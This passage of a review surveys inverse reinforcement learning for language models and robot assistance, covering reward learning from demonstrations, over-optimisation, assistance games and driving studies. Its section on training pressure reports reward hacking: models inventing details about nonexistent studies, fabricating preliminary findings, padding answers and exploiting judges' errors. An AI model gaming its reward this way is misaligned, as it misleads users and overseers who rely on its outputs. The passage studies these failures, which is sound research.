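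The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the usual case for IRL, which is that cloning errors compound, while a model trained with an inferred reward can depart from the demonstrations and still serve their purpose. In robotics, though, much of the benefit of practice comes from learning to recover from mistakes, and a language model cannot delete a token it has written. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) illustrated the difference with a toy environment in which 10% of moves went wrong. Practice raised the success rate of the paper's IRL method by over 11% when the agent could return from a wrong move, but made much less difference when it could not. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are less restricted, because they can correct an earlier step in a later one.

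In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic objection that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it, and that the language model's own outputs add none. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions.

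In practice, training a reward model first helped when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise texts. The versions with and without a reward model used the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser (DPO). In the version with a reward model, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. This version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher.

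Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so more prompts did not explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward function for summaries is simpler than a good policy for writing them, so a model can learn it more accurately from the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as a full-sized one.

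The explanation also predicts that the gap will close when judging is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues tested this on two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point at most. It disappeared when they instead scored summaries by their overlap with a particular reference summary, because a reward model then has to learn the reference text itself. These results support Ng and Russell's argument that rewards are more succinct than policies. However, the experiments used comparisons, and a demonstration doesn't include a worse answer for the reward model to compare with the good one.

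### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The model's own answers can fill that gap. Sun and van der Schaar describe fine-tuning and adversarial imitation as two ways of matching the demonstrator. Fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to answers the demonstrator wrote, which pushes it to cover everything in the data. Adversarial imitation penalises it for writing answers the demonstrator probably wouldn't, which lets it concentrate on a few kinds of good answer.

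Wulfmeier and colleagues compared IRL with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models. Their main method minimises the average, over the demonstrated tokens, of

−log π(a | s) + λ [ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) ]²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. Up to scale, the bracket is the reward that the policy π and the values V imply for a noisily rational demonstrator. The second term keeps these implied rewards small and ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows. It doesn't require the model to generate text, so for the smallest model, training takes little more compute than fine-tuning.

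On English-to-German translation, fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding the extra term raised the score to between 33.7 and 35.7 at all seven strengths tested. Gains on summaries and school mathematics were smaller, but the answers were more varied. Also training the model on its own outputs added variety but hardly any accuracy. GAIL was difficult to use at all, partly because a language model's output determines when the text ends. If every token earns a negative reward, the best policy is to stop at once, and with positive rewards the model often wrote up to the length limit.

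The rewards from the version that used the model's own outputs also reflected quality to some extent. The correlation between a summary's total reward and its word overlap with a human summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for the reward implied by plain fine-tuning. On the mathematics problems, the correlation between reward and a correct answer was only 0.17.

Those problems expose a limit of demonstrations, which often contain an expert's answer without the reasoning behind it. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through countless lines of reasoning, and fine-tuning it on the expert's answers would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoided this sum by rewarding only the final answer. A critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and either picks one as the expert's or declares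 a tie. The model earns reward when the critic picks wrong or declares a tie.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method beat fine-tuning and the other methods without an answer checker by 13.7 points on a number puzzle and 8.2 points on general mathematics. In poetry writing, its win rate against the expert's poems was 19.1 points higher than theirs, with GPT-5 as the judge.

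Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a model whose only reward is a separate judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the reference set. On three tasks with checkable answers, they withheld the checker from their method and used it to score the results. The table shows the share of correct answers on new problems, with the largest judge they report for each task.

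| Task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Number puzzle written as code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The learned reward did at least as well as the checker, although Bou and colleagues trained it for longer. The comparison with fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the reference answers included no reasoning, so the fine-tuned model had to learn to produce products directly, while the other model could work them out first. Fine-tuning did better in the chemistry task, where reasoning seems to matter less. The first two rows therefore show the value of practising with a reward when the data lacks reasoning, more than that of inferring what the demonstrator wants.

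Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. When biomedical scientists were asked to pick the generated abstract from a pair, they chose the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. Five AI judges chose the real one 35% of the time, compared with 4% when a fine-tuned model wrote the other abstract. But the model's later abstracts cited preliminary findings, which it must have made up because it saw only the titles. A reward learned from expert writing can therefore favour whatever makes a text look expert.

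*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a third comparison, on everyday requests. The reward depends on only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier learns which combinations of these features distinguish the demonstrations from the model's answers. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties.

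| Model and demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Fine-tuning, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 answers for adults and children | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 of the same kind | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B, the same 4,000 answers | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 answers to other prompts | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Adding the learned reward after fine-tuning helped in every row, so fine-tuning had not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. Some of the gain may come from the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which fine-tuning never uses. To check this, Wiliński and colleagues also trained fine-tuned models to maximise the average of those two scores, without inferring anything from demonstrations. In the first row's setting, these models reached only 73.8%, so learning how to weigh the features mattered.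 With Gemma, they reached 75.9%, well above the result with the learned reward. Despite the paper's title, other AI models wrote all the demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about inferring what people want.

### What happens when training pushes harder

The formula for the best policy also shows that a learned reward is more dangerous when the penalty for leaving the starting model (λ) is weaker, because the reward model's mistakes then have more effect on the result. If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point, the error multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

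In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that the gap grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar deterioration with DPO, and says retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. Some reward model errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour some kind of answer the language model can learn to produce.

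Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured such errors in small Qwen and Llama models. As a stand-in for true quality they used the average score of two larger reward models, which also labelled the comparisons for training the small reward models. They put all the scores on a common scale and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in learned reward)

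After 600 training steps, the unsupported share was between 41% and 66%. Quality levelled off without falling much, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They then asked the models plain factual questions, and separate questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. An honest answer to the second kind is that the model cannot verify the study, law or town.

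| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
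| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to answers that explained how to look something up. Yet each agreed with 79.8% of the comparisons held back from training. They are like two reward functions that fit the driver's trips equally well but predict different destinations once the roads change. Here the environment stayed the same, and training alone led the models to produce answers for which the comparisons were a poor guide. Human inconsistency can't be the cause, because no people labelled the data. However, quality was also measured by a model, though independent AI judges agreed with it on about 86% of the pairs they checked.

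Wang and colleagues randomly checked some outputs against the better measure during training. When they raised the share checked from 2% to 20%, and reduced the penalty for each violation to match, the win rate rose by about 4 points. With human judges, each check would take someone's time.

Rewards learned from demonstrations fail in the same way if engineers stop updating them. In Wiliński and colleagues' first setting, the initial classifier had learned that longer answers looked more expert. When they froze it and trained the fine-tuned model against it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate ended at 58.1%, compared with 79.0% from fine-tuning alone. By then, the frozen classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a fixed AI judge that rewarded biomedical abstracts. The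 reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

Engineers can use the same demonstrations to remedy this, with no new human labels, by repeatedly retraining the classifier to tell them from the model's latest answers. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, this kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. But a reward that engineers keep refitting to one model's current mistakes has the same weakness as GAIL's discriminator, and there is little reason to expect it to guide a different model well. A fixed reward is easier to reuse, and it can work if the model has no easy way to exploit it. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen classifier reached 83.7%, close to the updated classifier's result. They knew to remove length because they could inspect eight named features, which the reward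 models in Wang and colleagues' study did not provide.

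## How an agent uses an inferred reward to work with a person

Engineers who train a language model usually infer a reward first and use it afterwards. A robot that helps someone cook has to infer what the person wants while both of them are working, and each one's actions affect what the other does next.

### Two uses for a partner's reward

Some partners have aims separate from the agent's, and the agent infers their rewards only to predict what they will do. A self-driving car that needs to merge has its own passenger to deliver, so the next driver's hurry to get home matters mainly because it affects whether that driver will brake. A kitchen robot should instead adopt the cook's aims, but it still has to predict the cook's actions because the most useful thing it can do depends on what the cook does next.

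An agent can adopt a person's aims without copying their reward function exactly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that infers from a person's morning routine that they want coffee. The robot should earn reward when the person gets coffee, not when the robot does.

If the inferred reward is wrong, the merging car makes a bad forecast, which the other driver's next move may correct, whereas the kitchen robot works towards the wrong meal.

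### The inference-and-planning loop

In both cases the agent can repeat the same steps:

1. Hold several candidate rewards, each with a probability.
2. Watch the person's next action, and raise the probability of the candidates that made it likely.
3. Work out what the person would do next under each candidate, by planning as they would.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected value given those predictions, then return to step 2.

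Step 2 is Bayesian IRL applied to one action at a time, usually with the noisily rational rule.

Suppose a person is making either soup or salad, and the two are equally likely. If the robot fetches a bowl, it saves 10 seconds if the meal is soup and costs 12 if it is salad. The expected value of fetching is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 second, so the robot should wait. Then the person steps towards the stove, which has probability 0.8 if they are making soup and 0.3 if they are making salad:

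P(soup | step) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.727

Fetching is now worth 0.727 × 10 − 0.273 × 12 = +4 seconds, so the robot should go.

There was a 55% chance that the person would step towards the stove, in which case fetching the bowl would gain 4 seconds. Otherwise the robot would leave the bowl alone. Waiting was therefore worth 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 seconds on average, assuming the bowl would be as useful one step later, which often isn't true. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals during a task, notes that inferring a goal late limits how much a helper can do, while helping towards the wrong goal can carry large penalties.

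The robot could also ask. After the step, a truthful answer would let it fetch the bowl only for soup, which would save 0.727 × 10 ≈ 7.3 seconds on average. That is 3.3 seconds more than it would save by fetching without asking, so the question is worth asking if it takes less than 3.3 seconds.

If the person always walks to the stove first, whatever they are cooking, that step has probability 1 under both meals, so the probability of soup stays at 0.5 and fetching still has a value of −1. A robot that assumed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 would fetch anyway, because its model of the person is wrong. Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, suggests inferring the rationality parameter β along with the reward as a partial safeguard. If someone's actions look poor under every candidate reward, the probability shifts towards low values of β, and the robot's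 predictions become less confident. This wouldn't help at the stove, because walking there looks sensible for someone making soup.

### When the person reacts to the robot

The loop so far predicts what the person will do without considering the robot's future actions, an omission Dragan points out in the basic noisily rational model. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes planners that first predict where other cars will go and then treat them as moving obstacles that nothing can influence. Such planners can be far too cautious and may even stop a car from moving at all, a failure known as the "frozen robot".

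Suppose a driver in the next lane loses 1 point by slowing down and nothing by carrying on. With β = 1, the driver slows down with probability 0.27. If the self-driving car starts to move over, carrying on becomes risky and would lose the driver 3 points, so the probability of slowing down rises to 0.88. A planner that uses 0.27 whatever the car does will rarely find a chance to merge.

Other planners assume the opposite, that the driver will see the car's whole plan and accommodate it. Fisac and colleagues warn that this can make a car aggressive, since it cuts in where its plan relies on the driver giving way. Real drivers can't see the plan and may speed up to close the gap.

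If the car predicts a driver who is predicting the car, the reasoning could go on forever. Fisac and colleagues stop it by fixing an order of moves and a time limit. In each half-second step the car acts, and the driver sees that action and responds:

P(a_H | s, a_R) ∝ exp( Q_H(s, a_R, a_H) )

Q_R(s, a_R) = sum over a_H of P(a_H | s, a_R) × [ r_R + V_R(s′) ]

Here a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot car, Q_H and Q_R are the values of those actions to each of them, r_R is the car's immediate reward, and V_R(s′) is the value to the car of the state that follows. The calculation starts five seconds ahead, where there are no later actions to consider, and works backwards, so each step can use both parties' values for the next one. Because computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, the method uses a simplified model of the cars' movement for these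 five seconds and a detailed model only for the next half second.

A car that can predict when drivers will brake can also take advantage of them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars were becoming more aggressive as designers adopted game-theoretic models, and it formally defines courtesy. More accurate prediction won't solve this problem, because the car's own reward leaves out courtesy. Fisac and colleagues note that a designer can penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly.

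### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a game between a person and a robot that should serve the person. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, such as which meal to make. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

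The robot is scored by the person's actual reward, so it has a reason to wait or ask whenever the information is worth more than the delay, without the engineer adding a separate rule. The person also has a reason to make θ clear, since a better-informed robot is more helpful. Ordinary IRL corresponds to a special case in which the robot responds as well as possible to a person who acts as if the robot weren't there.

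### Demonstrating and teaching

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them often shouldn't act as they would alone, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved with an example about office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

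Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 points to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so a pure demonstrator makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 points. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ is 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person would have lost 0.02 points on their own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's turn.

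The person does best by making one of each whenever 1 + 50 exceeds 92 times the value of the preferred item, which is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). A robot that expects this behaviour will still respond the same way, so neither the person nor the robot has a reason to change.

The same effect appeared in grid simulations where the robot used maximum entropy IRL. A demonstrator who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited other valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, even though its algorithm assumed ordinary ones.

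A robot can learn still more if it expects the person to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a cook who wants soup and a robot that initially expects salad. The cook pauses instead of chopping spinach. A robot using standard IRL fails to infer that the cook wants soup, but a robot that expects teaching infers it from the pause, reasoning that a cook who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach.

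This creates another regress, because the value of an action to the cook depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the cook values. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, which is a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. With four recipes and β = 5, the cook and robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. But the simulated cook was teaching only in the 97% case, so the comparison doesn't show how the robot would do with a cook who isn't teaching. There may also be several fixed points. For example, pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either meaning works if both partners expect it.

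Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, cut the regress off after a few levels. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a tall shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs two at the side. The person places a block at the side. For the wide shape this was the only good move, while for the tall shape it was one of two equally good moves, so a standard IRL robot updates to

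P(wide | side) = b / ( b + (1 − b)/2 ) = 2b / (1 + b)

where b is the probability it gave the wide shape beforehand. If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, and the robot completes the tall shape. If the person had placed the block on top, the robot would also have completed the tall shape. The person therefore has no move that leads to the wide one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes the person anticipates how the standard robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes. A person who wanted the tall shape would place their block on top, because this rules out the wide shape and leaves the standard robot with less doubt. Their robot therefore infers that a block at the side means the wide shape. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

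The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person. Someone who wants the tall shape but places a block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot is still easier to control, since the person always has some way to get the shape they want. This control benefits people only if they discover the convention, and the paper doesn't test this with people.

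### Why assistance games are hard to solve

When two agents share a reward but have different private information, known exact methods can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the person's only private information is θ. An imaginary coordinator can plan for both agents by choosing the robot's action and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. The robot then only needs to track the current state and the probability it assigns to each possible θ.

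With 5 actions and 20 possible goals, there are still 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, such rules at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. But planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold remains intractable in general.

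*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round the person sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. The paper's efficient algorithms eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of rules would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which an assistant's designer cannot ensure.

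When a robot serves several people with different preferences, they may act strategically to steer it, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Misleading the robot means choosing worse options, and the paper explores how far this reduces the incentive to do it.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger game manageable by fixing a model of the person in advance and training only the assistant. The task is to build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1 point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

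PPO, the trial-and-error algorithm used in several earlier experiments, barely learned to help. An assistant that doesn't know the goal places most of its early blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra rewards for its own correct blocks, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network uses the history of the game to estimate which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward will follow. A search program adapted from AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, uses these estimates to simulate possible futures and choose an action. The network then trains on the results. It replaces the explicit Bayesian updates in the loop of inference and planning. With the same simulated person, the assistant built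 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage didn't depend on extra computation during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted the person's next action without seeing the blueprint, as autocomplete predicts code. They made the other by training that model further to copy an expert human assistant. The table shows results with a more realistic simulated person.

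| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The copying assistant had recordings of only nine building sessions with the expert, while AssistanceZero practised at length in simulation, so some of the difference may come from practice. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that it doesn't suit this task because a judge can hardly tell whether a single step to the left was helpful.

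In another study, 16 people built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying orders. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed other wrong ones itself.

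The choice of simulated person mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several models of them. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probability to what people did when building alone.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
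| Plans for reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloned from recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloned, combined with planning for reward | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Knowing what someone wants was not enough to predict how they would go about it. The models that planned for reward had access to the blueprint, and therefore to the true reward, but they predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants. The cloned model predicted actions best but built too slowly. Combining cloning with planning produced the best assistants.

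### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the goal would be a hidden description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that only fooled the simulated user would still score badly, because the judge would have the real task description. But the assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's errors, as language models do with errors in learned rewards.

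*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without training. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several interpretations of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

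The calculation also allows for users who correct mistakes. In the soup example, suppose the person can call out "salad" early enough that a wrong trip wastes 2 seconds instead of 12. Fetching the bowl before the person has moved then saves an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 seconds. A truthful answer would raise this only to 5, so a question that takes more than a second is no longer worth asking. In one set of question-answering tests, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers.

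On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. The users were language models in the question-answering tests and a simulator in the household tasks, so REVOIR still needs testing with real users.

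In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system with people on a construction task where the partners had private views of the goal. The full system, which infers from the partner's actions what they are thinking, needed fewer steps and earned more trust than the same system without that inference. It also beat a policy trained in advance on many pairs of goals.

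## Driving and robot studies of coordination

The loop of inference and planning needs a prediction of the person's next action, which can come from an inferred reward or a cloned policy. The most direct way to test whether the reward helps is to give the same robot each kind of partner model and compare the results. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated cars in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction).

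### Merging in front of another driver

A robot car is in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the car has to move left while another driver comes up from behind. The robot car can let the driver pass and then merge, or it can merge in front. Merging in front earns more reward because the car loses less time, but the driver has to slow down to make room.

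The driver was a program that received the robot car's plan and planned five steps ahead. Its reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The reward-based partner model used the same features and planning method, so IRL only had to estimate the weights. The other model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements from what both cars had just done and what the robot car planned to do, which amounts to behavioural cloning of the driver. Both models were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

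| How the car predicted the driver | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | Driver near a car moving at constant speed | Merged in front |
| Cloned policy | The same kind of recordings | Never learned to merge in front |
| Cloned policy | The robot car's own encounters with the driver | Never learned to merge in front |
| Cloned policy | Its own encounters, plus some in which the car already behaved optimally | Matched the reward-based model with about ten times the data |

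A car that learned by trial and error with PPO, without any model of the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse. For the best cloning result, Swamy and colleagues describe the final performance as equal, but they also report that, on average, the car with the cloned model waited for the driver to pass.

Practising with the driver didn't help the cloned model because the car never tried to merge in front of the driver. The network had no examples of drivers making room in its training data, so it predicted that merging would hardly affect the driver. The car therefore waited, which produced more recordings in which nobody made room. The optimal encounters broke this cycle, but in practice, an engineer couldn't collect them without already knowing how the car should behave. Recordings of people merging in front of each other might work instead.

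The reward-based model avoided the trap because one of its features was closeness to other cars. A driver who dislikes being close to another car will slow down when one moves in, so the model predicted this response before it had any examples of it. But recordings of a driver alone on the road can't show how much the driver dislikes closeness, so the weight on that feature presumably came from its starting value. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based model would also have got stuck with a different starting point and no recordings in which one car influenced the other. So part of its advantage came from knowledge the engineers supplied, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment.

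### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

Real drivers won't match the model exactly, so Swamy and colleagues replaced the driver with eight altered versions but kept the reward-based model's assumptions the same.

| Driver | How it differs from the assumed one |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Doesn't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away as soon as the robot car angles towards its lane |
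| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car in its own lane more than a car beside it |
| Limited controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot car |

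With little data, the car earned more reward using the reward-based model than the cloned model with all of these drivers. With more data, the cloned model matched the reward-based model in most cases but never exceeded it, although Swamy and colleagues gave the cloned model optimal encounters where they could. Some of the altered drivers were slower or less aggressive than the original, which made it easy to merge in front of them. The reward-based car tried to do so from the start, so it sometimes earned the maximum reward without further training.

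The reward-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and the car scored better because of the mistake. The car's planning program looked only a short way ahead, so it undervalued the time that merging would save later. Suppose merging in front gains the car 2 points within the planning window and 6 points afterwards, but loses it 1 point if the driver slows down and 3 points otherwise. With an accurate prediction, the car calculates a score of 2 − 3 = −1 for merging, so it waits. With the wrong prediction, it calculates 2 − 1 = 1, merges, and ends up with 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 points.

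This is a weak argument for inferring rewards, because a better planner would remove the benefit, and the same mistake could cause a crash on another road. Swamy and colleagues say that wrong assumptions might combine badly with short-sighted planning in other environments. They expect cloned models with enough data from the right situations to do better on average.

Swamy and colleagues also trained both models only with the original driver and then tested them with the altered drivers, which is close to zero-shot coordination. The reward-based model transferred better overall. It still predicted that slower drivers would let the car in, while the cloned model predicted these drivers poorly because their behaviour was unlike its training data. The reward-based model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. Both models performed as well as before with the lane-predicting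 and blind-spot-protective drivers.

The choice of task also affected these results. In an earlier version, the robot car approached from behind and was meant to get the driver to move out of its lane. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so Swamy and colleagues designed the merging task to make the prediction matter.

The merging experiment used no real drivers, and most of its altered drivers still planned to maximise some reward. People may depart further from the model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building experiment, models that planned with the true reward predicted real builders much worse than a clone did. The merging experiment is therefore good evidence that a roughly correct model of goals saves data and helps with unfamiliar partners, but only for partners who roughly pursue those goals.

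### Working on the same object

None of the studies of people working beside robots repeats this comparison by giving the robot a cloned model of its partner while keeping the planning the same. Most compare a robot that infers rewards with one that takes commands, has a fixed reward, or infers rewards in another way. Only a few include a method based on imitation.

One of the earlier studies, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), used an industrial robot that held a box while a person pretended to refinish its surface with a brush. People wanted the box at different places and angles, and the robot had to work out each person's preference. Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by specifying both the human's and the robot's actions. An algorithm sorted these sequences into four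 types by how often each action followed each of the others, and Abbeel and Ng's method inferred a reward for each type. When a new person started work, the robot estimated their type from their hand movements and positioned the box accordingly.

Thirty-six other people then worked with the robot, and the analysis included 30 of them. Each person worked with it three times, once when it followed their voice commands, once when it used the inferred rewards, and once when it used rewards an expert had written and adjusted by hand. The average completion times were 107.4 seconds with voice commands, 102.8 with inferred rewards and 111.4 with hand-written ones. The differences were not statistically significant. Times varied much more with voice commands than with inferred rewards, with standard deviations of 33.0 and 8.3 seconds, because some people took a long time to find the right commands.

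Participants worked from four positions, and a later analysis of the same data found that the best method depended on the position. Directing the robot was significantly faster at one position, where a few simple commands were enough, but the robot with inferred rewards was faster at two others. Some participants also said they preferred to be in control and that the automatic robot made unnecessary movements.

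The participants' ratings were more favourable. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used inferred or hand-written rewards than when they directed it, although a robot that waits for commands has little chance to anticipate. They also found the robot more responsive with inferred rewards than with hand-written ones. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this difference to how people were grouped, since the expert had grouped them by their final position and the algorithm by their sequences of actions. The algorithm's tables of which action follows which were already a simple cloned policy for each type of person. A comparison with a robot that acted on those tables would have shown whether the inferred rewards added anything.

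A study from Delft, *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024), did include a robot that copied people. In the study, 24 people aged 19 to 77 each carried a clothes hanger together with a robot arm. The hanger could go in three places, and the robot was never told which one the person had in mind. Each person also chose an order for moving the hanger across, moving it down and rotating it, and tried to keep to that order.

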